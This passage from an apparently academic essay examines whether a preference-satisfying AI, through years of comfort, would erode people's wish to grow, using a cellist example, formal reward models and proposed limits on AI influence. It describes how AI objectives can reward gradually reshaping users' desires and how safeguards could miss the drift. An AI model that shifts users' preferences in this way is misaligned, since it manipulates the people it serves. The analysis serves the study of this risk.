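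These five students resemble the cellist at thirty, who sides with her wish to practise but spends the evening on the sofa. On Watson's view, wanting to want effort follows naturally from valuing it, though the two aren't quite the same.

When interviewers asked specifically about personal values and identity, students did not describe AI as changing either. The researchers thought the seven students who limited their use differed mainly in having practical strategies, such as setting clear boundaries, rather than stronger values. On this evidence, people's behavior can change long before their values do. That is encouraging for the reply, because an AI that asked these students what they valued would still have values to serve.

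But some of their remarks suggest how those values might eventually change. Six students questioned whether programming skills were losing their value. One found it demoralizing that AI could do in three seconds what had taken her so long. Another estimated that about half the class used AI and said he would be more tempted if it were 90 percent. If students conclude that a skill is no longer worth learning, they may stop wanting to learn it for what seem to be good reasons, much as the cellist might after hearing an accurate forecast of her progress.

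The effects on enjoyment were mixed too. Eight students felt less accomplished when AI had helped them, but five said AI relieved the frustration of being stuck. Many still thought programming was essential, and a few thought AI had made understanding it more important.

Thirteen volunteers from one course can't show how common any of this is. They also received extra credit for taking part and watched a one-minute demonstration of AI writing code before answering most of the questions. A student talking to a researcher has some reason to praise effort, and people may keep saying they value hard work after they have stopped caring much about it.

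None of these researchers directly asked people what they want to want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, for example, sorts survey answers by the qualities people want AI systems to have. A direct study could ask the same people every year how much they want to practise something, how much they would like to want to, and whether they would mind losing the wish to want it. If their interest fell while the wish stayed strong, they would be in conflict, as the cellist was at first. If the wish fell too, the researchers would still need to ask why, because some people would have thought it over and changed their minds.

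Studies should follow the same people over time and ask about learning separately from AI. *Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* surveys Chinese students in four waves, but it takes a new sample each time (a repeated cross-sectional design), so it can't track how one person changes. Its measure of intrinsic motivation also combines interest in AI with interest in completing learning tasks. A student who grew fonder of AI while losing interest in their subject might appear unchanged.

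### From minutes to lifetimes

The objection is about what decades of AI service would do to people. The existing studies cover much shorter periods, and most of them don't measure second-order desires.

| Study | Time spent with AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One session of 10 to 15 minutes | Ability and effort |
| Wu and colleagues | Short online tasks | First-order desire: interest in a task |
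| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | First-order desire: liking and wanting an AI's company |
| Suh and colleagues | Five assigned weeks, with a survey a year later | First-order desire: motives for using AI; also control over its use |
| Li and colleagues | An academic term | Ability, with rough measures of effort |
| Fan and Liu | Students' own use, of varying length | First-order desire: reported change in motivation to learn |
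| Tran and colleagues | About one semester | Stated values, the nearest to second-order desire |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Single conversations | Signs of distorted beliefs, judgments and actions |

Short experiments can show that an effect is possible and sometimes what causes it. The month-long trial, for instance, shows that AI can change a first-order desire, which makes it somewhat more plausible that AI could change a second-order one. But short experiments can't show how large an effect would become over many years. If separation distress kept rising by 2 points a week, the average participant would reach the top of the scale in little more than half a year, which nobody expects. Similarly, the students who became more motivated over 8 to 12 weeks may have been responding to the novelty of the lessons.

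The one-year follow-up suggests that effects can fade, but its participants had finished their assigned sessions and gone back to using AI as they liked. The cellist's case is different because her AI would never stop looking after her. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of persistence could reinforce itself, because each problem a person hands over makes the next one feel more tiresome to do alone. This is reasonable, but their experiments were too short to test it.

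The stage of a person's interest may also matter. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* draws on a four-phase model: something catches a person's interest, the situation sustains it, a more personal interest emerges, and that interest becomes well developed. In the later phases, people return to the activity of their own accord. The paper argues that AI could interrupt this process by removing the early engagement it depends on. If so, a cellist who had played seriously for years might keep her interest through a great deal of comfort, while one who only suspected that she was missing something would be more likely to lose it.

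Researchers could run longer tests without AI. Retirees and people who inherit wealth can go decades without needing to work, and researchers could ask them whether they still wish to become more capable or to care about different things. Self-determination theory implies that their answers would vary. People who kept choosing difficult things and getting better at them should stay motivated, while comfort should do more harm to those who lost their sense of competence or control.

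Even then, the comparison would be imperfect. Most retirees have spent decades developing skills and interests because they had to, and they may be losing energy or health for reasons unrelated to comfort. Heirs usually live among people who still need to be competent and who admire competence in others. Russell fears that a whole culture of learning would decay once nobody needed it, and a study of comfortable individuals within today's culture can't test that.

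Nearly all the participants in these studies also grew up before capable AI existed, so they formed their ambitions without it. A child whose AI has helped with everything since age five may never form such ambitions, in which case a study that looked for a decline in them would find none.

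## Rules that limit how far an AI may change what people want

Designers can limit what an AI may do to people's wishes without waiting for decades of evidence. But they need a way to state the wish they are protecting, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the DR-MDP has no direct way to do this. A low score for a comfortable evening doesn't show whether the cellist dislikes the evening itself or how a thousand such evenings would change her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a fuller model could let people score the change from one set of preferences to another. A preference about such changes is called a meta-preference.

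### Meta-preferences in economics and AI

Some economists wrote about meta-preferences, or people's desires about their own desires, long before AI researchers did. George (1984), in *Meta‐Preferences*, used them to reconsider what free choice means. In the book *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) argues that markets shape people's tastes poorly, even by economists' own standard of efficiency, because they don't account for meta-preferences.

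George (2001), in *Unpreferred Preferences*, attributes the failure to a lack of property rights. A factory has little reason to stop dirtying a river that nobody owns. Similarly, a company that gives a man a craving he would rather not have pays nothing for it, because the law recognizes no property right in his preferences. George concludes that markets too often change preferences for the worse and too seldom for the better, as judged by the people who have them. He thinks the problem has grown as people have made less for themselves and bought more.

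An AI company could be in the factory's position, charging the cellist for pleasant evenings and losing nothing when her wish to be musical fades. If she had a property right in her preferences, the company would have to buy her permission before changing them. She would ask a high price at thirty, but she might give permission for free by forty if the wish had already faded.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, brought these ideas to AI. They distinguish meta-preferences from "preference-change preferences", which are about how a change comes about. The cellist may have a meta-preference for loving Bach and a preference-change preference for getting there by playing, in which case she would object to a pill that had the same result. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one.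 For example, if someone can't stand opera but vaguely wishes he liked it, that wish alone doesn't justify making him sit through it.

A person who disapproves of one of her desires may or may not want to lose it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, such as a film that someone wishes he didn't enjoy but may have no plans to give up. One of the two authors, by contrast, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on so much good food. An AI that noticed the cellist's guilt about the sofa would still have to find out whether she wants her desire to change.

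Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. They accept that a chronic illness can change that wish. The dispute is over whether ten comfortable years can change it too, and a difference in stability over one lunchtime is little evidence either way.

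### A penalty for losing the wish

In the illustration with challenge and comfort, *H* steps of challenge earn 2*H* points and *H* steps of comfort earn 6*H* - 10. Suppose the person who wants growth can also score the loss of that desire, and gives it -50. Comfort then earns 6*H* - 60. The two tie at 15 steps, with 30 points each, and comfort scores higher from 16 steps on. Without the penalty, it scored higher from three steps on.

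Like a stronger initial objection, a larger penalty only protects her from AIs that plan slightly further ahead, one step for every 4 points. If each step is a day, she would have to score the loss at more than 1,450 points to be safe from an AI that plans a year ahead, and at more than 14,590 for one that plans ten years ahead. Few people could say which of those two scores better matches how much they mind a loss.

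The penalty does correct one fault. If the cellist enjoys her idle evenings and scores comfort at 3, an AI that looks only one step ahead gives her comfort at once. The penalty lowers that step's score to -47, so the AI offers challenge instead, and she no longer has to pretend to dislike comfort to protect her wish.

This works because a single comfortable evening is certain to end the wish. If each comfortable evening has only a 1 percent chance of ending it, the expected penalty is half a point. Comfort then scores 2.5 against 2 for challenge, and the short-sighted AI provides it every night. After 300 nights, there is about a 95 percent chance that the wish is gone.

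Designers could instead subtract points for the loss at every later step. With a penalty of 5 points a step, a contented evening would be worth only 1 point, and comfort would score lower than the alternative over any horizon. But the contented person doesn't regret her change, so the penalty could only be based on the wish she used to have, which brings back the rigidity of initial reward.

The other way to protect her desire to grow is to forbid the AI from ever doing anything that ends it. No amount of later enjoyment can then justify giving her comfort that would end that desire. Ruan takes a similar view of social value in general, holding that at certain critical thresholds a gain of one kind cannot make up for a loss of another.

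A fixed limit has drawbacks. The cellist might seriously ask her AI whether she should give up the cello. An honest conversation could end with her deciding to, so the AI would have to avoid the conversation or dishonestly steer her away from that decision. The limit would also protect a passing whim as absolutely as a lifelong ambition. Almost anything, including a good novel, has some small chance of changing what a person cares about, so an AI that could take no risk of doing so would be close to useless. In practice, designers would have to decide how much risk to allow, and over what period.

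### Five limits on an AI's influence

Kanwal and Tran use limits with tolerances of this kind. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, an AI estimates how well a person's life is going over a whole course of events and tries to improve it. The AI may choose only among policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences, after Franklin and colleagues. The name is a little misleading, since designers impose the constraints and the cellist may never have expressed any of them.

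One constraint is inner coherence, which limits how much conflict there is between the layers of a person's preferences, such as her short-term wants and her commitments:

Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh

D_coh measures how strongly the layers of her preferences θₜ disagree about what to do in the situation sₜ. The discount γ is at most 1 and can make later conflicts count for less. The limit ε_coh is the largest total the designers will tolerate. Kanwal and Tran have in mind cases like a parent who works longer and longer hours for his family's sake and, as a result, hardly sees them.

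This constraint may be worse than useless for the cellist. Suppose each evening that she wants the sofa and wishes she didn't adds 1 point of conflict, with no discount. If lessons would take three years to make her want to play, they would add 1,095 points. If comfort would gradually end her wish in one year, it would add 365. A tolerance of 500 would therefore forbid the lessons but permit the comfort. People who are trying to change usually feel conflicted for a while, and removing the ambition is often the quickest way to end the conflict.

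Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is her preferences at the end. The dissatisfaction is high if, by her final preferences, she would rather a readily available alternative had happened. As with other tests of endorsement after the fact, the cellist passes easily once she is content. But the lessons could fail the test if the evaluation came during her discouraging second winter.

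Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. If the period included the years when she still wanted to be musical, the test would count her objection to where she was heading. It would also count objections that a person had when younger and later learned were mistaken.

Bounded influence limits how far the AI may move a person from where she would otherwise have been. Its formula compares her expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

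Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]), with Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step and Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

The function d measures the distance between the two, δ caps that distance at each step, and B caps the total. This constraint has the best chance of detecting gradual comfort, because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Suppose researchers could measure the strength of her wish on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose also that it would have stayed the same under the baseline but falls by half a point a month with the AI. If δ is 10, the AI breaks the limit in the twenty-first month.

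Small changes in the set-up can hide the drift. If the designers restart the comparison every January from the person she has become, the gap never exceeds 6 points, yet after ten years she has lost 60 points without a breach. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on each shift, but their formula caps the whole gap between the two paths. A team that followed the description and allowed one point a month would find no violation in any month and would have to rely on the budget B. The formula also compares averages, so a policy equally likely to strengthen her wish or weaken it by the same amount might appear to have no influence.

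The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is her life without the AI, a year of successful lessons counts against the limit just as a year of erosion does, because the limit measures the size of a change and not its direction. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Compared with a year with a good cello teacher, the lessons would count as a small change and the evenings on the sofa as a large one. That seems right, but only because whoever chose the baseline had already decided that she ought to develop as a pupil does. If the designers chose the ordinary life of her neighbors, who all have similar AIs, the fading of her wish might look normal.

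Epistemic integrity requires that the factual beliefs a person's preferences depend on not become less accurate on average. Like a rule against deception, it prohibits the flattering program but not the comfortable evenings.

The last constraint is empowerment under uncertainty. When the AI is unsure what a person wants, or when her preferences conflict or keep changing, it should keep her options open, including her ability to change what she believes and wants. This would strongly protect the cellist at thirty, since her preferences conflict. But as her wish fades, her preferences stop conflicting and become stable. The AI can then be rightly confident about what she wants, so the constraint relaxes.

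An AI could therefore satisfy most of these constraints while gradually eroding her wish, and whether it satisfied bounded influence would depend on choices that Kanwal and Tran leave open. They say that the five constraints are "not uniquely correct" and that the distances, tolerances and baseline all involve moral commitments. They sensibly suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. A playlist generator may need none of these constraints, but an AI that looks after someone for forty years would need all five and probably more.

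### Asking first and checking later

One protection that doesn't require measuring anyone's mind on a scale is to ask permission. Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender system can predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it should check whether she is comfortable with that change before showing her the item. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content and so help them avoid unwanted reactions.

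The comparison works best when a single item has a strong effect. No one film will make the cellist give up music, and if the AI warned her before each one that it might make her very slightly less ambitious, she would soon get annoyed and turn the warnings off. The AI could more usefully ask her permission for a whole pattern of viewing. For example, if it turned out that people who spend most evenings as she does tend to lose interest in their old ambitions, the AI could tell her so at the start of the year and ask whether she minds.

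She could also make commitments in advance, which Kanwal and Tran mention as a way to keep everyday choices in line with deeper ones. A commitment doesn't have to bind her for long. At thirty, she could record a message explaining what she hopes to hear in Bach and ask the AI to play it to her every year. At forty, she may listen and still go back to her film. But she would at least have decided against the wish rather than forgotten it, and the AI would not have had to overrule her.

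Periods without the AI could provide some evidence about the baseline. If she spent every August without it, she and others could compare what she wanted in September with what she had wanted in July. The comparison would be rough, because a month may be too short to revive a wish that took years to fade, and she might just be irritable for the first week or two. Her friends would also still have their AIs, so she would learn little about a world in which people needed her to play. Breaks would be more informative if a company assigned them to users at random and compared the groups.

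The way an AI helps may matter more than how often it is absent. Franklin and colleagues describe a loop in which people's behavior affects their skills, their skills affect their preferences, and their preferences affect their behavior. They report that people, on average, prefer activities they find easier. A cellist who practises a little finds playing easier, so she may like it more and practise again. If the AI plays for her, she may instead lose skill, like playing less and practise less. An AI tutor that made her attempt a passage before demonstrating it would be what behavioral scientists call a "boost", a measure that builds people's abilities.

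The loop doesn't always favor growth, though. Lying on a sofa is easier than almost anything, which puts practice at a large disadvantage in the early months.

Each of these measures is easier to judge if someone checks what people want and whether it has changed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should show users what it takes their preferences to be. If a man has watched several musicals from the 1970s, it could ask whether he really likes them or whether it should treat them as an anomaly. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites a proof that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behavior without making assumptions about what is normal or good. So nightly records of the cellist on her sofa can't show whether she is doing what she prefers or failing to do it. Asking her is at least another source of evidence.

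The economics paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes asking people whether they identify with a preference, or with a change in their preferences. Their answers would distinguish a cellist who is glad to have lost her ambition from one who regrets losing it. But the AI should not ask the question itself if its score depends on the answer, because it could pick a time, such as a Friday night, when people are more likely to answer in its favor. An outside body could ask on fixed dates, beginning before the service starts, and include people who use the AI less or not at all.

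This might reveal changes that no individual could report. Suppose that each year one in ten users stops wanting to learn anything new, compared with one in fifty similar people without the AI. The comparison would show that the AI probably contributed, even if all of those users were content and none suspected it. It would not show that the change was bad, but people about to sign up could decide whether to take that risk.

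Investigators could then look for the cause. Franklin and colleagues recommend auditing for "sludge", meaning design features that serve a company by making it harder for people to act in their own interest, or easier to act against it. In the cellist's case, an auditor might find that the next film starts automatically while booking a lesson takes four steps. Fixing these features would be quick and would not require a theory of the self.

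### What AI developers' rules cover

Large AI developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and says it plays a crucial role in training them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company aims to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

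Some rules deal directly with emotional reliance on AI. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes guidance for GPT-5, an earlier model that OpenAI trained to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. Clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and how the model should respond to it.

Rules like these address the most visible kind of dependence. The cellist may have no feelings for her AI. She might speak to it for five minutes a day, to order dinner and pick a film, and a company that watched for long sessions or declarations of love would see no cause for concern. A promise to serve her benefit covers more, but it leaves open whether the cellist at thirty or at forty judges what benefits her.

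No published study seems to have tested whether such rules keep people's longer-term wishes intact. The closest evidence is the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues with warmer and colder AI, which suggests that a rule about an AI's manner could affect what people want. A direct test would have to give some users a model trained under the rule and others a model trained without it, and follow both groups for years.

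Companies also have reasons to interpret their own rules leniently. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to avoid unwanted influence even in an AI built purely for its users' good, and that economic pressures on commercial systems often conflict with that good. If George is right that nobody pays for damage to preferences, those pressures will not go away on their own.

Strict rules can do harm too. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude should be especially careful not to let users become attached to it or dependent on it, and objects that this is hard on people who have no other relationships. For such people, an AI that discourages attachment may protect a wish for human company, or it may just leave them isolated.

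### Whose idea of good development

That disagreement is hard to settle without some view of how people ought to live, and the same seems true of every limit discussed so far. Setting a tolerance for inner conflict, choosing a baseline and defining unhealthy attachment all require someone to decide what good development looks like. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to meta-preferences and related repairs to the idea of preference satisfaction. They argue that each repair relies on judgments about human flourishing and authenticity from outside the theory, because preferences alone can't determine which preferences to discount. Franklin, who proposed meta-preferences for AI, is one of the paper's core contributors.

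Edelman and colleagues propose replacing bare preferences with "thick models of value", which would record why a person wants something and separate values such as love or responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions. They believe designers can do this without imposing any one vision of the good life, much as grammar limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

Recording reasons would help the cellist in some cases. A note that she wanted to hear for herself what her friends hear would show the AI that playing the suites to her every night did not fulfil the wish, even if she had begun to say that her life was full of music. The comparison with grammar is less convincing. A model that classes her wish to be musical as a value and her liking for the sofa as a taste already favors the wish, and her contented neighbor could fairly reply that he values ease. Edelman and colleagues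 also describe work on such models as still mostly theoretical.

A more promising answer is to let people set their own limits. Franklin and colleagues point out that even the usual conditions for an idealized preference, such as full information and calm reflection, are meta-preferences, since some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. The cellist could therefore choose which wishes the AI must not weaken, whose judgment to trust if she seems to be losing one of them, and how often someone should check. Her neighbor could decline all of these limits. The designers would offer the options without having to judge which of the two lives is better.

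The designers would still have to decide what happens to people who choose nothing, which is probably most people. Protecting everyone's ambitions by default would favor growth over drift, and protecting none would do the reverse. Asking everyone at the start would reduce the problem, but the designers would choose how to word the question, which could affect the answers.

They would also have to decide how easily a person could lift a limit she had set. If the cellist can cancel it instantly, she will do so at forty without thinking it over, but if she can't cancel it at all, she is stuck with a decision she made at thirty. A waiting period seems a reasonable compromise. She could cancel at any time, but the limit would stay in place for another three months, while she talked it over with a friend or a teacher instead of the AI. That might be enough to revive a wish she had merely neglected,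 though if the wish had gone altogether, she would still cancel once the three months were over.

Ashton and Franklin also warn that a system required to obey people's meta-preferences could aim to change those too, and its other changes would then count as legitimate. They say nobody knows how easy this would be. The cellist would therefore do best to set her limits before the AI has done much for her, and without its advice. A child who has had an AI since the age of five can't do that, so her parents would have to set the first limits for her, as they already do with bedtimes and music lessons.

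## The argument that the reply undermines itself

Limits on an AI's influence would matter less if its goal of satisfying preferences already gave it reason enough to protect people's desire for growth. The reply from second-order desires implies that it does. The argument against the reply has four steps:

1. A preference-satisfying AI supports people's growth only because they want to grow.
2. Years of comfort from the AI weaken that want.
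3. Nothing in the AI's goal makes it preserve the want.
4. So by serving people, the AI removes its own reason to help them grow.

The argument doesn't require the want to disappear completely. An AI that weighs one desire against another will stop arranging lessons once the cellist's wish to be musical counts for less than her desire to stay on the sofa. The argument does require step 1 to be about what people want at the time. If the AI still acted on a wish she had ten years ago, it would have a reason to help even after she had lost the wish.

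Removing one's own reason to help isn't always a fault. An AI that cooks someone dinner has no reason to cook her another an hour later, because she is no longer hungry. If lessons worked and the cellist came home impatient to play, her wish to want to practise might also end, because it had come true. The argument is about cases where what the AI provides ends the wish without fulfilling it.

### Self-defeating, self-effacing and self-undermining

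"Self-undermining" is easy to confuse with "indirectly self-defeating", a term Parfit (1984) defines in *Reasons and Persons*. A theory is indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve the aims it gives him makes him achieve them less well. In one of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The man never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he can't lie convincingly. He promises the only passing driver a reward for taking him home, but she can tell that he wouldn't pay once he got there, so he spends the night in the desert. Being someone who keeps promises would have served his self-interest better.

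A theory is self-effacing if, by its own standard, everyone should come to believe some other theory. If people followed it successfully, nobody would believe it any more. Parfit denies that this would make the theory self-defeating or false.

Neither term fits the AI. If it aims for people to have what they want, it does very well, since the contented cellist gets everything she asks for. It also keeps that aim for her whole life. Only her desire ends, and the AI's reason to support her growth ends with it. Here, a goal is self-undermining if pursuing it removes, without fulfilling, a desire that one of the goal's expected benefits depends on.

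Whether this is a fault depends on why people chose the goal. Parfit thinks a theory of rationality can be self-effacing and still be the best theory, because a theory has to be true but doesn't have to be believed. He also defends indirectly self-defeating moral theories, though *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes that defense. But people choose an AI's goal for its effects, so they have made a mistake if they chose preference satisfaction partly because they expected it to keep them growing, but not if they only ever wanted their preferences satisfied.

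### Must, would or could

Step 4 could mean that the AI must remove its reason to help, that it would do so under certain objectives, or only that it could.

"Must" is too strong, because some people are happier with demanding desires than with easy ones. Parfit describes a writer called Kate, whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. She works so hard that she sometimes collapses from exhaustion and is depressed for a while, but if she cared much less about the books, she would find her work boring. Even an AI that aimed only at Kate's happiness would have a reason to preserve her ambition, unless it could give her an easier desire that made her just as happy.

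A claim that something "could" happen needs only one possible case, and the example of challenge and comfort provides one. This refutes the reply if it is meant as a guarantee, but it does little to refute the weaker claim that a preference-satisfying AI would usually help people grow.

The claim about certain objectives is more useful, because designers can check whether it applies to what they plan to build. It also has the best support, since the formal models show which objectives reward an AI for making people content. How far it extends to real people depends on the three premises.

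### Whether a lost wish can still count

The objection to step 1 is that a desire can still matter after the person has stopped having it. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviors. He pays regularly into a preservation fund. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. During those fifty years, he wanted Venice to be saved even if he later lost interest. If all of a person's desires count equally, no matter when he has them, it may be worse for him to stop paying.

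Bruckner's *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* defends a view like Moreno's, that satisfying a desire someone no longer has improves how well off she was when she had it. If an AI took this view, it would have a reason to help the cellist grow after she had stopped wanting to, and step 1 would be false.

But such an AI would act in ways that are hard to accept. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry mattered any less. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that this old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. The same is true of the cellist who drifted away from music. If the AI acted on her old wish, it would press her to practise at fifty because of what she wanted at thirty.

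Past desires may also be outweighed. In the Venice example, fifty years of caring outweigh the few years the man has left. But the cellist might want to be musical from twenty to forty and then live contentedly until ninety. If both strength and duration count, her old wish would have to be more than two and a half times as strong as her later preference for ease to outweigh it. Someone who had an AI from the age of five might have almost no earlier desires to weigh against later ones.

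*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems closely aligned with people's historical preferences could anchor them to obsolete values and, if widely adopted, could also slow changes in a society's values.

Designers could make step 1 false only by building an AI that sometimes gives people what they used to want instead of what they want now. Few people who ask for an AI that serves their preferences have that in mind.

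### Whether comfort would weaken the wish

A defender of the reply can say that step 2 describes an AI doing its job badly. Someone who wants to grow prefers a life with some difficulty. An AI that served this preference would refuse some requests, as the parent in Russell's example stops tying the child's shoelaces, and would never supply unlimited comfort.

Rationing comfort may only slow the loss of the cellist's wish, though. Suppose each comfortable evening has a 1 in 2,000 chance of ending it. If she has one every night for ten years, the chance that she loses the wish is about 84 percent. If the AI limits her to three a week, the chance is still about 54 percent. The AI also can't ration all of the comfort. Even if she works hard at her lessons, she still lives in a world where superb music is free and nobody needs her to play.

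The defender is right that an AI could cut her comfort further if it knew the risk and gave her wish enough weight. But step 3 is about whether the AI's goal gives it a reason to do so.

A different objection is that the wish to become better may be too deep to fade. Some people who have no need to work go on learning difficult things all their lives, and they would plausibly do the same with an AI. But Parfit calls the loss of ideals commonplace, and the wish may be weaker in other people. Even if Step 2 is false of some people, an AI could still leave a great many others less interested in growing.

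Existing studies have found changes in effort and interest over minutes or weeks, but none has followed people's second-order desires through years of comfort. They therefore can't settle whether comfort weakens the wish, which makes step 2 the least certain premise. Nobody can be more confident that an AI would remove its reason to help than they are in that step.

### The wish to keep the wish

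The best defense of the reply is to dispute step 3. Many people want to keep their desire to grow, and an AI that served this want would protect that desire.

Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, makes a similar point about a case from Dale Dorsey. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that makes her want, just as strongly, to remain a pilot. If satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, the two options seem equally good. Yu replies that Faith probably has other desires left out of the story, such as a desire to keep the desires that make her who she is. If her desire to be an astronaut has a strength of 5 and the protective desire a strength of 3, passing the tests satisfies both, for a total of 8. Taking the pill satisfies a new desire worth 5 but frustrates the protective one, for a total of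 2.

For the cellist, the defense can work one day at a time. On any day when she wants to keep her wish, an AI that judges her whole future by what she wants that day has a reason to avoid anything that would end the wish. The next day she still has it, so the AI has the same reason again. If the AI succeeds every day, she never stops wanting to grow.

The defense requires an AI that both looks far ahead and judges the outcomes by her present preferences. An AI that maximizes real-time reward may also plan decades ahead, but the longer horizon gives it more contented years to count, so it may become less protective.

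*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023) examines the disagreement behind this. On what Dietz calls the proactive view, giving someone a new desire and satisfying it is good for her. On the reactive view, only satisfying the desires she already has can benefit her. Brian Barry summed up the reactive view as "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". The reply's defender needs an AI that takes the reactive view, because such an AI would get no credit for making the cellist content.

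Dietz finds the reactive view attractive but hard to formulate. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may have done her no good, but now that she wants the book, it seems good for her to get it. So if the cellist became content by accident, even a reactive AI would presumably start serving her contentment.

One possible rule is that a desire doesn't count from the point of view of someone deciding whether to create it. An AI that followed this rule couldn't justify making the cellist content by pointing to how much she would enjoy it. But once she was content, the desire would count, and the AI could look back on the same change as a benefit. Dietz thinks nobody attracted to the reactive view should be happy with that.

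### What the protective desire has to do

Even with the right kind of AI, the defense works only if the cellist has a protective desire, it outranks her present comfort, the AI detects it, and the AI's service doesn't wear it away.

The cellist may have no desire to keep wanting what she now wants. Yu notes that people can want potato chips without wanting to go on wanting them. The desires they want to keep are the ones central to their identity, like a lifelong fan's devotion to the Boston Red Sox. A woman who grew up playing in orchestras may feel this way about music, but someone who only suspects that her friends hear something in Bach probably doesn't. Yu also thinks that people want to avoid artificial changes to their psychology, and contrasts coming to like classical music because of a drug with coming to like it because friends play it. That desire would protect the cellist from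 a pill, but it might not protect her from ten years of pleasant evenings, which would seem as natural to her as her friends' company.

If she does have a protective desire, it may be too weak. Suppose Faith's pill also gave her a desire to be rid of her old ambition. If this desire had a strength of 3, the pill would score 5 and the tests would still score 8. At a strength of 6 the two options would tie, and above that the pill would score higher. Yu accepts this result. Faith's example also makes the choice unusually clear, because one pill ends the desire. A single evening on the sofa does almost nothing to the cellist's wish, so the pleasure of the evening can outrank the risk every time. To avoid this, the AI would have to compare whole patterns of evenings.

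The same theory can also count against her wish. Yu imagines someone who would rather be a violinist than an engineer but has no talent for music. He would be poor and think little of himself as a violinist, but happy and able to support himself as an engineer. Yu thinks this person has some reason to replace his desire. An AI that reasoned this way might decide that a struggling cellist should give up, even if it had counted her protective desire correctly.

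The desire could be hard to detect because it may show only when something threatens it. The Red Sox fan would be unhappy at the thought of losing her devotion, and would avoid anything she expected to extinguish it. The cellist doesn't expect a film to extinguish anything, so she gives the AI no sign of the desire. The AI could ask her, and while her desire is strong she would probably give a clear answer.

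The cases get harder when her answers start to change. She might have changed her mind about the wish, or she might be tired that week, or drifting. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on aligning AI with people whose moral preferences change over time, argues that an AI should follow some changes and perhaps ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused them, and the paper says researchers still need methods for finding that out.

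Finally, the protective desire has to survive the AI's service. The evenings that weaken her wish to be musical may also weaken her wish to keep that wish. Designers could guard against this by recording the protective desire at the start and having the AI follow the record. But then the AI would follow the record even if she had changed her mind for good reasons, which is the same rigidity that made past desires a poor guide.

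So step 3 is false of a preference-satisfying AI that judges the cellist's whole future by her present preferences, as long as she has a strong protective desire and the AI knows about it. This is a success for the reply, but it makes her growth depend on a second desire that may be no more durable than the first.

### Adding a still higher desire

A person could have a further desire to keep the protective desire, but this would only delay the loss if an AI removed her desires one at a time, as in the procedure Zinke describes. Each extra level of desire would only add more delay, and few people have many levels to add.

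Extra levels of desire might not even delay the loss if comfort is the cause. Pleasant evenings make her think about music less often, so her wish, her wish to keep it, and any desires above that could all fade together rather than in order.

A desire with a different source might do more. The cellist could object on political grounds to any company changing what she cares about without her agreement. Her friends, reading and voting might sustain this conviction long after she had stopped thinking about Bach. It isn't a higher desire in any useful sense, and it could still fade eventually, but it would be less likely to fade at the same time as the others.

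Every added desire raises the question of what protects it, so the regress starts again. Only something that doesn't depend on her desires can end it, such as a rule the AI follows no matter what she comes to want. But then the AI's support for her growth would no longer rest only on her wanting it.

### If nobody misses growth

Suppose the argument is right and the wish fades in everyone, so that people are content and nobody wants to be different. A defender of the AI can ask what is wrong with this, and may add that contentment is a perfectly good way to live.

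By assumption, people at that time have everything they want, so a critic can't answer by pointing to an unmet desire. The critic has to appeal instead to what people wanted earlier, how they came to change, or the value of growth itself.

Earlier preferences are the easiest of these for the reply's defender to accept, since they are still people's own. People today are deciding what to build, and many of them want their later selves to keep growing. In an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and spontaneity expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to values he now finds worthless. By the same reasoning, people who think growth is worth wanting may refuse to build an AI that would make them stop wanting it.

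However, people who hope to grow usually expect to become wiser. Parfit says that someone who expects this should give more weight to her later values than to her present ones. The contented people of the future could also insist on their own values, for the same reason that Nagel's young man insists on his. The argument gives today's designers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give people grounds for complaint once they are content.

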